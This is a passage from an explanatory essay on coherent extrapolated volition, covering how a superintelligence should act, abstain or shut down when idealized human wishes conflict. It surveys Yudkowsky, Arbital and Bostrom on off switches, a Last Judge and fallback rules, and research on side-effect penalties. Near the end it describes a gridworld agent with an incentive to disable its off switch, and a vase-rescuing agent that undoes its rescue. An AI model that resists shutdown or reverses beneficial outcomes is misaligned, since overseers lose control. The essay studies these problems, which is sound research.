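# Is It Safe for a Powerful AI to Do Nothing When Idealized Human Wishes Disagree?

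## What are extrapolated wishes, and when do they count as disagreeing?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. The AI would be guided by what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the people they wish they were, rather than by its builders' orders or a written list of moral rules. It would work out these wishes, act on them where humankind agrees and hold back where it does not. Yudkowsky (2004) described the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

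Yudkowsky worried about written rules because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and ten commandments cover ten of them at best. An AI that followed the list faithfully would override everything it left out. It might protect people from harm, for instance, while taking away their liberty. People also change their minds about morality. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky edited for the online reference work Arbital, uses the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Anyone who fixes the rules today risks locking in similar mistakes.

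### What one person would want

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but hardly help him, since he chose it only because he thought it held the diamond. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if such gaps in their knowledge were filled.

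In the box example, the step from Fred's actual wish to his extrapolated one is so short that it is easy to miss. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is how a superintelligent AI should be coded. Fred would need years of study and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. His present self might not recognise the person he became. Some of his present wishes are still relevant, though. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips.

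Extrapolation also does more than fill in missing facts. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If that hope grows as he matures, the later Fred will be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred has decided on it.

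Extrapolating other people's wishes is plainly open to abuse, because anyone can claim to know what others "really" want. Yudkowsky accepts this objection when humans do the extrapolating, because people are bad at it and too fond of running each other's lives. He thinks a helpful friend should not extrapolate past what the other person would readily agree to, and should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thinks different precautions apply to a very powerful AI, since one that warned Fred and then carried out a fatal wish on his orders would have killed him just as surely as if it had shot him.

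### From one person to humankind

CEV applies the same operation to everybody alive and takes into account what they would want if they "had grown up farther together". Because people shape one another, the AI would model individual minds and their influence on each other rather than extrapolate each person in isolation. It would do this only to reach conclusions about the population. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. That could be enough to act on, even if the AI could predict little about any one person.

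He guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity. He also meant CEV to be temporary, and called it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose is to find out what people would want in its place. That might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three of the ways an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action, but warned that the categories were ad hoc and that he expected to replace them.

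*Spread* is unpredictability in what the wish would be. For example, the best anyone can say may be that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. On larger questions, spread can come from the extrapolation itself. In a comment on his post *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky acknowledged that a person who heard the same arguments in a different order might settle on different values. He tentatively suggested that the AI search the many possible orders and see how far the results agree, instead of looking for one correct path.

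*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you would complain that you had wanted one if you did not. Better prediction would not help, because the AI already knows how you would react in both cases. Behavioural experiments show a milder form, in which some people prefer onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. According to Arbital, that is no reason to refuse to deal with such a person. One could let them choose from all the toppings at once, or just make sure that the pizza is not poisonous.

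*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree once someone told him where the diamond was. His rejection of the plan to kill Steve is at a medium distance, because it would seem obvious to him in hindsight only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous.

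Distance and spread count more against some kinds of action than others. Yudkowsky imagines that our far-off future selves have an 80% probability of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This may be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An uncertain and barely intelligible wish should therefore count more as a reason to forbid an action than as a reason to take one, and the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'".

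### Coherence

Extrapolated wishes are coherent when many people's wishes strongly agree, have little spread or muddle, and face no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky says it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

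Whether humanity's wishes disagree depends on more than how many people hold each wish. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10%. This would not give the 10% what they want, but it would stop the AI from treating the majority's wish as the wish of humankind. Similarly, Arbital suggests that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

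The amount of agreement the AI needs depends on what it would do with it. Steering humanity into one narrow future takes a great deal of consensus, while ruling out one narrow future takes much less. Beyond that, Yudkowsky offers no formula and says only that the variables are matters of degree. This is a serious gap because somebody has to choose the threshold before the first extrapolation can run. A high threshold makes it hard to change anything, while a low one could let a majority do terrible things to the rest. Yudkowsky concedes that even his own version might allow this. If 80% of humanity turned out selfish on extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

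### Why the design holds back

He refused to build in a safeguard against that outcome, and his refusal explains much of the design. He believed that programmers do not deserve a larger say over the future than anyone else. He also expected that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into the code, he would get at least three wrong, and everyone would have to live with the errors.

Yudkowsky tested the principle by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Telling them to adopt his morals would be useless. He could tell them not to trust their present selves, and to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world along with their own, and he thinks they would give him the same advice. The programmers may keep a veto. While the AI can still be stopped, they can switch it off or appoint a "Last Judge" who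 approves or rejects the predicted outcome, but they may not change the outcome to suit their own preferences.

The other motive is honesty about the result. The AI is meant to find out what humankind wants, and Yudkowsky accepts that the true answer may be "nothing in particular". If programmers kept altering the procedure until it gave a definite answer, they would be answering a different question. He does allow them a few attempts, for example with a different limit on how far to extrapolate, provided they keep the search small and look only for coherence. But he calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no", and a young AI should not guess when spread and muddle grow too large.

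Two remarks in the essay fit poorly with this restraint. Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," conceding that no design is neutral. He also says that if the programmers call the project off, humanity will be "no worse off than before". That may be right compared with the day before the project began, but he also believed at the time that careless AI developers were on course to destroy the world. On that view, humanity would still be in mortal danger. He partly admits this when he says that trying another version of the extrapolation might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish.

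### Disagreement on one matter, on all matters, and no answer at all

People who ask what happens "if CEV fails" may have quite different failures in mind.

- **Wishes disagree on one matter.** Extrapolated humanity coherently wants not to be killed by a paperclip-making machine but has no common view on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the killing and leave the pizza alone. This is abstention: the AI takes no action on a matter because the wishes about it do not cohere, and it carries on elsewhere. As Yudkowsky puts it in a remark that LessWrong, a discussion site, reproduces, the AI should act only on the coherent parts and otherwise keep acceptable options open.
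- **Wishes disagree on every matter.** The AI can tell what people would want, and finds nothing on which they agree. Arbital treats this as a suspicious result. If a procedure reports that people do not even share a wish to stay alive, its designers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition and ought to rethink it.
- **The wishes cannot be extrapolated.** Here the AI has no set of wishes to compare, because people's minds or their future development are too unpredictable. Yudkowsky grants that enough spread would finish CEV as a solution, since nobody could then speak of what humanity wanted even in the way of first aid. He wanted such an attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

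The harm from doing nothing depends on how widely extrapolated wishes disagree and on what is at stake. Few people would want an AI to intervene in a disagreement about pizza toppings, but abstaining on a single matter could be very harmful if that matter were whether to stop a war. When wishes disagree about everything, or cannot be extrapolated, the AI is more likely to shut down entirely or use some other fallback, meaning whatever its design tells it to do when its main instruction gives no answer. The conflicts that look worst today may not be disagreements between extrapolated wishes. Much disagreement rests on factual mistakes or on hatreds that people would rather not have, and Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove a good deal of it.

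### How the proposal stands

Yudkowsky declared the 2004 essay "already obsolete" in its own text, two days after writing it, so its rules are not a finished specification. He had come to think that he was confusing a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and that the rules about coherence belonged mainly to the description. If every change needed near-unanimous support, people might never escape the programmers' first attempt. He kept the rules in the published version to show that he was still working on the problem, and said he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

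Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal, but for a later AI. On Arbital, he describes it as an ideal target for people who are already extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals. He considers it unsuitable for the first advanced AI because the mission is open-ended, the definition is recursive, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define precisely. He argues that the first advanced AI should be a more limited system that removes the immediate danger by carrying out some fairly simple task. CEV might then be a goal for the second that everyone on a project could accept.

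In 2023 Yudkowsky added an even more pessimistic note about a scheme in which people's representatives bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one person dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery then gives everyone else a 99% chance of heaven (+1) and a 1% chance of hell (−100). Its expected value is slightly below zero, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky had missed this flaw himself, and he concluded that anyone who could miss it is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also concluded that humans at their present level of intelligence probably should not try, even with a long time to deliberate.

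The objection to holding back applies to any AI that acts on idealized wishes only where they agree. If such an AI could stop a disaster but doesn't because the wishes about it don't agree, it has decided the outcome for everyone the disaster affects. A reader commenting on the Arbital article made a similar point about a person who wakes up as dictator of the world and wants to be fair. People would justifiably object whether the dictator shared out all resources equally or did nothing.

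## What do the published designs tell the AI to do when wishes do not cohere?

The published texts on CEV contain about ten separate instructions, and under several of them the AI keeps intervening in the world rather than doing nothing. Some instructions apply when people's extrapolated wishes conflict, some when the AI cannot work out what people would want, and some when people agree on something terrible. The AI would stop a plague under one instruction but let it run its course under another.

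### Leaving options open

The definition of CEV limits the AI to acting "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Yudkowsky explains that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions nobody has made yet, and that making them may change people's extrapolated wishes. Where the AI cannot predict what people will decide, he wants it to wait and keep the options open so that living people can still make those decisions.

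How many choices this rule covers depends on how far the AI has extrapolated. Someone who has not settled what kind of person to become may be unpredictable on millions of smaller choices, but extrapolation can also make people more predictable. In one of his examples, you cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but if you were a nicer person you would predictably move to Australia. An AI that stopped extrapolating early would protect your choice between two cities, both of which you would end up rejecting.

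Yudkowsky later applied the same advice to a single extrapolated person, whose wishes might settle in any of several stable positions, which he calls attractors. He says the AI should "not try to decide itself" between them. It is harder to say what keeping options open requires in practice, because someone else may be about to eliminate one of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reads the rule in much the same way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the AI cannot predict a wish with fairly high confidence, it should hold back rather than act on a wild guess. It may still know the broad outlines of what people would want, for instance that they would not want everyone to live in constant agony, and it should act to keep events within those outlines. Bostrom also thinks the AI could begin with rough estimates, since people can already tell that humankind would prefer rich and happy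 lives to sitting on stools in a dark room in pain. The AI would refine its estimates by studying human culture and psychology, and would follow its current estimates while it did so. For example, if it guessed that people would condemn simulations full of suffering, it would not run them needlessly to learn more.

### Saying yes and saying no

Yudkowsky sets a lower bar for wishes to forbid something than for wishes to bring it about. Either kind of wish can require the AI to act, so the lower bar isn't a preference for inaction. In the cheesecake example, the AI has to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes. The AI stays out of a matter only when neither kind of wish is strong enough.

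Ruling out a future differs from steering humanity into one in how much of the future the AI closes off. Suppose there were only a thousand possible futures. An AI that ruled out one would leave 999 open, while an AI that steered humanity into one would close the other 999. The distinction disappears when the AI rules out 500 futures, because that is the same as steering humanity into the other 500. Yudkowsky's rule is consistent with this, since it requires more consensus when the AI would close off a larger share of the future.

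The rule is harder to apply when people can describe the same aim as either blocking a harm or providing a protection. In Arbital's version, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could probably prevent it. Bostrom worries that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an "ungenerous blocking vote" could stop it from protecting animals or digital minds, whose own wishes might not count in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky's rule favours the animals if the aim is to ban one cruel practice, since that closes off very little. It may not favour them if the aim is to protect every animal from every harm, which would remake farming and much of wild nature.

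### Why he demoted these rules

When Yudkowsky declared his essay obsolete, he complained that its coherence rules put "too much inertia in the system". He reasoned that a requirement to compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules. A society that requires compromise for any change must also compromise to drop that requirement, so the requirement is almost impossible to remove once in place.

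Suppose the programmers set the threshold at 90% agreement, and 70% of extrapolated humanity would prefer 60%. The 70% cannot change the threshold because they fall short of it, so the AI keeps a threshold that most of humankind would reject, simply by doing nothing. This favors whoever wrote the first version, an influence that CEV was supposed to remove.

He therefore wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, without something like a political compromise, though he would still like to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules. He also said that an initial dynamic should not begin with irreversible steps. For the same reason, he refused to start with an AI that served each person's extrapolated volition separately, even though that would avoid much of the need for agreement. Humankind could later move from a collective procedure to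 an individual one, but individuals acting separately could not redesign the rules that governed them all.

He still allowed the coherence rules in the starting procedure, as long as they did not stall it. But he now saw a downside to holding back, at least when the question was whether to replace the procedure itself.

### What a young AI does when it cannot tell

Yudkowsky gives a separate instruction for a young AI that finds too much spread and muddle to reach an answer. It may leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a "deterministic controlled shutdown". He does not say how it should choose among these options.

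If the AI calls a programmer, a human settles the question and the AI may be able to continue other work. If it suspends itself, all its work stops, though presumably someone can restart it. If it shuts down, the attempt ends. All three fit his demand that a failure be visible and safe, but only in the sense that the AI does no damage through a bad guess. Bad things could still happen while the AI is off.

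Calling a programmer, the most modest of the three responses, is possible only while the AI is "young." Yudkowsky expects that somebody will eventually make the last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion, after which the programmers will have no special role. Before then, the AI is probably too weak for its abstentions to matter much to the rest of the world.

### Shutting down because people agree

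People might also agree that they do not want this kind of AI. If their extrapolated wishes are that nobody should act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky calls this an escape hatch and says he did not have to add it as a separate clause. In his example, people might not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. The AI would then learn to predict them successfully, and would predict that it should stop.

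Bostrom also says the AI should safely shut itself down if it establishes with sufficient probability that humanity's extrapolated volition is for it to do nothing.

An AI that stops because humankind refused its help looks the same from outside as one that stops because humankind could not agree on anything. But only a refusal gives the AI anything like people's consent to stop. When wishes merely conflict, the AI stops even though some people may desperately want it to continue.

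### How many attempts?

Answering a question about how the AI would make wishes cohere, Yudkowsky describes a short three-step search that the AI could run before giving up.

1. Extrapolate far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and do not collide with long-distance vetoes.
2. If that does not work, try a different order of evaluation.
3. If that does not work either, fail, because humankind does not seem to want anything.

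"Order of evaluation" is the sequence in which the AI asks its questions. For example, it should ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what sort of AI Fred's volition calls for. The search adjusts one quantity, how far to extrapolate, and tests two orders. It stops at the first acceptable result instead of looking for the best one, and a human still checks that result.

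He sets these limits because every extra option gives the designers another chance to pick a result they like. Elsewhere in the essay he gives programmers "at least three tries" at the whole project, and he calculates that choosing among three options would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen options would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

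Unlike the search, the three tries are for cases where programmers stopped the AI because it would have harmed people even though it worked as designed. His suggestions for the next attempt include extrapolating from an idealized generic human, adding a push toward altruism, or inventing a civilisation of genetically varied people, all in the "99% niceness bracket". None of these would find out what people now alive want, so they are in tension with his warning against changing the question to get an answer.

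Arbital is stricter about repeated attempts. A project that needed a dozen tries at defining CEV would have something badly wrong with its method. Testing rejects only the versions with visible flaws, so the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws nobody could see.

Even so, if every reasonable definition of extrapolated volition failed to cohere, Arbital would have the designers find another notion of what it is to help people. That notion would still have to rule out handing someone orange juice that they don't know is poisoned. If two people could not agree on a juice, Arbital would even accept a coin toss. The 2004 essay instead says "then fail", meaning that the AI stops without helping anyone.

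### The Last Judge and the off switch

The human checks come before the AI is running freely. The Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, would review the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The programmers may also vote to stop the project. Yudkowsky's rule for all of them is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not."

The judge can wrongly reject a good future. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, so a judge with ordinary reactions could veto moral progress. He therefore asks whether the past should have a veto over the future at all.

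A judge might reject a good outcome, but without one the AI might go wrong unnoticed. Arbital illustrates both dangers with the ancient Greeks. If they looked at the result of their own CEV, the lack of glorious deaths in battle would horrify them, and they would be tempted to change the result. If they refused to look on principle and their AI had a fault, it might turn them all into paperclips. Arbital also notes that a simulated future could contain things that damage the mind of anyone who looks at it.

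One proposed compromise is to let a single volunteer look at the predicted future, while the programmers learn only whether the volunteer accepts it. Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning rejection. Without knowing the reason for a rejection, the programmers could not tune the next version to their own taste, but they also could not easily fix the fault.

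In 2004 Yudkowsky was unsure whether the project would need a Last Judge. He expected a finished theory to settle both that question and how to check the AI. Bostrom also leaves the matter open. He lists human review of the AI's plans as one of four main design choices, alongside its goal, its decision theory and its method of forming beliefs.

If the judge says no, the AI never launches. Yudkowsky's claim that humanity is then no worse off depends on what one compares the result with. The same applies to the off switch, which works only until launch. Neither the judge nor the off switch helps with a disagreement that appears years after launch.

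### When people agree on something terrible

The CEV texts also have a fallback for cases where wishes cohere but the result is monstrous. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy this power so much that even a minority's strong objections would not outweigh their enjoyment. A rule to do nothing when wishes disagree would not help here, because the AI would have the agreement it needs to act.

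Arbital's answer is to give the people who contributed to the project a vote in three stages.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It also extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and their extrapolated wishes either accept or reject the result for everyone. If they accept it, the AI acts on it.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback version.
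3. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely. People then rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The AI deletes any concern that extrapolated people have about passing the check, so that they cannot shape their wishes to pass it. It also deletes the contributors' hopes of getting something better from a later stage, so that they vote to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow, rather than because they would prefer another one.

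Arbital defends the second-stage filter as poetic justice. If it is acceptable to act without regard for others, then people who want to do so cannot complain when others leave them out. But the whole scheme gives the contributors more than an off switch. They can cause the AI to run on everyone's wishes, run on a filtered version, or stop. A choice among three outcomes is about 1.6 bits, the same amount Yudkowsky allowed programmers in 2004, and one of the three outcomes changes whose wishes count. The difference between stopping the AI and steering it is therefore a matter of degree.

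### Bostrom's controlled shutdown

Bostrom also considers an AI whose goal is to work out what is morally right and do it. This goal makes sense only if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the AI found that there were probably no such truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut down.

He then describes a less demanding version, built around what is morally permissible. The AI would choose, from the actions that morality allows, one that humanity's CEV would prefer. It would "undergo a controlled shutdown" in any of the following cases:

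- Some part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning.
- People are radically confused about what it means.
- Moral realism is false.
- The AI's makers acted impermissibly in creating an AI with this goal.

Bostrom ends the instruction by telling the AI to follow its intended meaning.

The list does not include disagreement between people. If extrapolated wishes do not favour any of the permissible actions, the instruction can be read in two ways. The AI may be free to take any permissible action, since none is ruled out. Or "what humanity's CEV would prefer" may have no well-specified meaning on that matter, in which case the AI has to shut down altogether. The last sentence of the instruction favours the reading people intended, but it is unclear which one that is.

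The moral filter also applies to standing by, so whether the AI may abstain in this design depends on whether allowing harm is wrong. If true morality requires a powerful agent to prevent a plague when it can, the AI must act even if wishes about the plague conflict. If morality contains only a few basic prohibitions, standing by may be permissible.

Bostrom himself worries that morality may permit too little. If an action is permissible only when no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into machinery for producing pleasure, killing everyone. Limiting the AI to permissible actions would then leave human wishes almost nothing to decide, whether or not they cohere.

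### The instructions side by side

| Source | Trigger | Response | Who decides next | The rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Humanity's future decisions are unpredictable | The AI keeps options open and waits | Living people | The AI still acts where wishes cohere |
| Yudkowsky | People agree only moderately | The AI may rule out a narrow future but does not steer into one | Living people | The AI still acts where wishes cohere |
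| Yudkowsky | A young AI finds too much spread and muddle | It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down | The programmers | Carries on without the AI if it suspends or shuts down |
| Yudkowsky | Extrapolation yields nothing coherent | The AI tries another order of evaluation, then fails | The programmers | Carries on without the AI |
| Yudkowsky | People agree that they do not want CEV | The AI replaces itself or shuts down | Extrapolated humankind | Gets the replacement, or carries on without the AI |
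| Yudkowsky | The Last Judge says no | The AI never launches | The programmers | Carries on without the AI |
| Arbital | Wishes conflict on some matters | The AI ignores those matters | Living people | The AI acts on everything else |
| Arbital | Wishes conflict on all matters | The designers suspect their method and rethink it | The designers | Carries on without the AI in the meantime |
| Arbital | The contributors reject the result for everyone | The AI tries a filtered version, and shuts down if they reject that too | The contributors, then the designers | Depends on the second vote |
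| Bostrom | The permissibility instruction is meaningless or confused, rests on a false view of morality, or was wrong to give | Controlled shutdown | He names nobody | Carries on without the AI |

### Pizza toppings, ageing and a pathogen

Three cases show how far apart these instructions can be.

Arbital's instruction works well when people's idealized wishes conflict over pizza toppings. The AI ignores the disagreement and makes sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Yudkowsky's 2004 rule for a young AI is less clear, because he refers to chaos "in the system" without saying how widespread it has to be. If a disagreement over toppings were enough, the AI would shut down and leave every serious problem unattended. He surely did not mean that, but the design would have to distinguish local conflicts, where the AI skips one matter, from general ones, where it stops.

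**Ending human ageing.** Yudkowsky gives ageing as an example of a "background rule", a feature of the world that applies to everyone, like a law of nature. He says he would choose the opposite rule, though his preference gets no extra weight. Suppose that, after extrapolation, most people want to end ageing, but a large minority with a clear and settled philosophy fears a society in which the old never make way for the young.

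The yes/no rule is little help to the majority that wants to end ageing. Ending it for everyone would steer humanity towards a very different kind of society. This could also be described as ruling out futures in which everybody grows old, but those are a very large share of the possible futures, so the AI would still need strong agreement to act. It therefore leaves ageing alone, and people go on dying of it. A treatment that each person could refuse would close off fewer options, but it would not satisfy a minority that objects to the resulting society.

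Other instructions give different results. If the AI is young and calls a programmer, one person decides for the whole species. Under Yudkowsky's revised view of inertia, a sufficiently strong majority might first rewrite the procedure and then end ageing under the new one. Under Bostrom's instruction, the AI would have to find out whether withholding a cure is morally permissible. Waiting for people to decide is also different here than in the pizza case, because many of them will die before the decision.

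Suppose somebody is hours away from releasing an engineered virus that would kill a billion people. If the AI is already running and people's extrapolated wishes are clear, it should step in. Preventing this release rules out a narrow slice of the future, so the AI needs relatively little agreement. Arbital's example of people who do not want a paperclip-making machine to kill them supports the same conclusion.

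People could agree that the virus must not spread and still disagree about the means, such as whether the AI may seal off a city or vaccinate people without their consent. If the AI considers the means separately and finds that wishes conflict, it can end up with permission to stop the virus but no permitted way to do it. Yudkowsky offers a partial answer. He guesses that people would want the AI to find a solution that is good enough across the whole range of their possible wishes, even if it is no one's favourite. The AI could then choose the measure that the fewest people find intolerable, provided at least one measure is good enough.

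The result also depends on when the virus appears. If the Last Judge is still studying the predicted future, the AI is not yet running and the virus spreads. It also spreads if the contributors have just rejected both versions of the extrapolation, or if a young AI has suspended itself over an unrelated muddle. Under Bostrom's instruction, the AI would shut down if it had concluded that moral realism was false, even if everyone on Earth wanted it to stop the virus. A young AI that left the problem pending would at least call a programmer, who would then have a few hours to decide on behalf of humankind, though CEV was designed to take that kind of decision away from programmers.

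## What does "doing nothing" mean for a very powerful AI?

Most of these instructions tell the AI to wait, leave a matter alone or shut down, but they rarely specify what that involves. For an AI that already runs part of the world, several quite different behaviors could count as doing nothing.

Suppose an AI has operated the flood barriers on a large river for ten years. They work so well that 50,000 people now live on a plain where 1,000 lived before. But the barriers also push water onto farms upstream, and the AI finds that extrapolated wishes conflict over whether to go on protecting the plain at the farmers' expense. Its instructions tell it to abstain, and it could do so in at least four ways:

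- It could switch itself off. The barriers stay wherever they happen to be, and all its other work stops too.
- It could keep running but withhold action on this one matter. It watches the river rise and leaves the barriers open.
- It could continue what it was already doing, and close the barriers at high water as it has for ten years.
- It could steer the world back to how things would have gone without it. It would take the barriers down, and perhaps move some 49,000 people off the plain, since they would probably never have settled there otherwise.

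The farmers get their way if the AI leaves the barriers open, and the residents get theirs if it keeps closing them. So whoever defines "nothing" in advance settles the dispute. To abstain, the AI needs a baseline, a course of events to compare its conduct with. Extrapolated wishes may not provide one, because people who disagree about the barriers will probably disagree about the baseline too.

### Penalties for changing things

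AI researchers met a similar problem on a much smaller scale. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which give it no reason to protect anything they leave out. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way. Nobody can list beforehand everything the agent should leave intact, so several groups proposed penalising it for changes in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives:

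task reward − β × distance (actual state, baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily change counts against the agent. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps. It still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

The researchers compared three baselines:

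- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with its earlier actions left in place.

"Doing nothing" here means taking a no-op action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. Krakovna and colleagues mention another definition from earlier work, in which nobody ever turned the agent on. The two definitions hardly differ for a household robot, but they could differ a great deal for a superintelligence, because people who know it exists may behave differently even if it never acts. For example, a government might stop looking for a cure that it expects the AI to find.

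### Sushi, a vase and a winding road

Each baseline can go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares.

In one experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. When the researchers penalised it for options lost since the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have changed the world permanently. This agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the interference, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

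The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. But in the world where the agent did nothing, the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. For example, if the agent loses 2 points for each such step and 15 steps remain, it would lose 30 points by keeping the vase safe and almost none by putting it back on the belt. It would keep its 50 points either way. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent did put the vase back. On a larger scale, an AI with this baseline could cure a fatal disease and then have a reason to make sure that the patients died.

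Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and receives no penalty on any step where it does not act. They tested it in five gridworlds, with a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. The stepwise version passed all five tests. The same agent with an inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt, and with a starting-state baseline it stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

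Krakovna and colleagues also got good results from the stepwise baseline, but they describe a case where it fails, in which an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

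The river poses the same problem as the winding road. If the AI measures its conduct during a flood against doing nothing for one step, the baseline is a flooded plain, so it could do nearly as much damage in some other way without any penalty. The equivalent of following the road would be to keep closing the barriers, which is what the farmers object to.

Delayed effects cause a further difficulty. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a supervisor will shut the agent down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty tracks a goal worth 1 point for every step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 250 points. If it does nothing for one step, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1 point, although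 the real difference between staying on and being off is 250 points.

The error comes from comparing an action with a single step of inaction and assuming the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. Turner and colleagues corrected it by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps in a row. An AI that abstains one day at a time could make the same mistake in reverse. Each postponement seems almost harmless because the AI could step in tomorrow, but if the wishes never cohere, the postponements together allow all of the harm.

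These penalties resemble Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open. Turner and colleagues preserve the agent's ability to pursue many goals because nobody knows which goal is correct. However, they measure what the agent could still achieve, so an AI might keep its own options open while people lost theirs, for instance if it destroyed a town that it could rebuild but the residents could not.

Newer methods still require someone to choose a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of Turner's penalty while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it still measures impact relative to a chosen baseline action. A stronger penalty pushes the agent towards that action, which doesn't help if the action is itself dangerous, such as letting go of the wheel of a moving car.

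*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers also use inaction as a reference value for judging how well an agent performs. It describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that compares the agent with one that hands every decision to a human. This gives a fifth meaning of "nothing", close to Yudkowsky's young AI calling a programmer. In the river example, the result would depend on whether anyone still knew how to work the barriers.

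*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies quitting as a safety behaviour for agents built on language models. It scores an agent's whole sequence of actions separately for safety and helpfulness. An agent that quits halfway leaves its earlier actions in place, so quitting is safe only if it is safe to leave the job half-finished.

### People have already arranged the world

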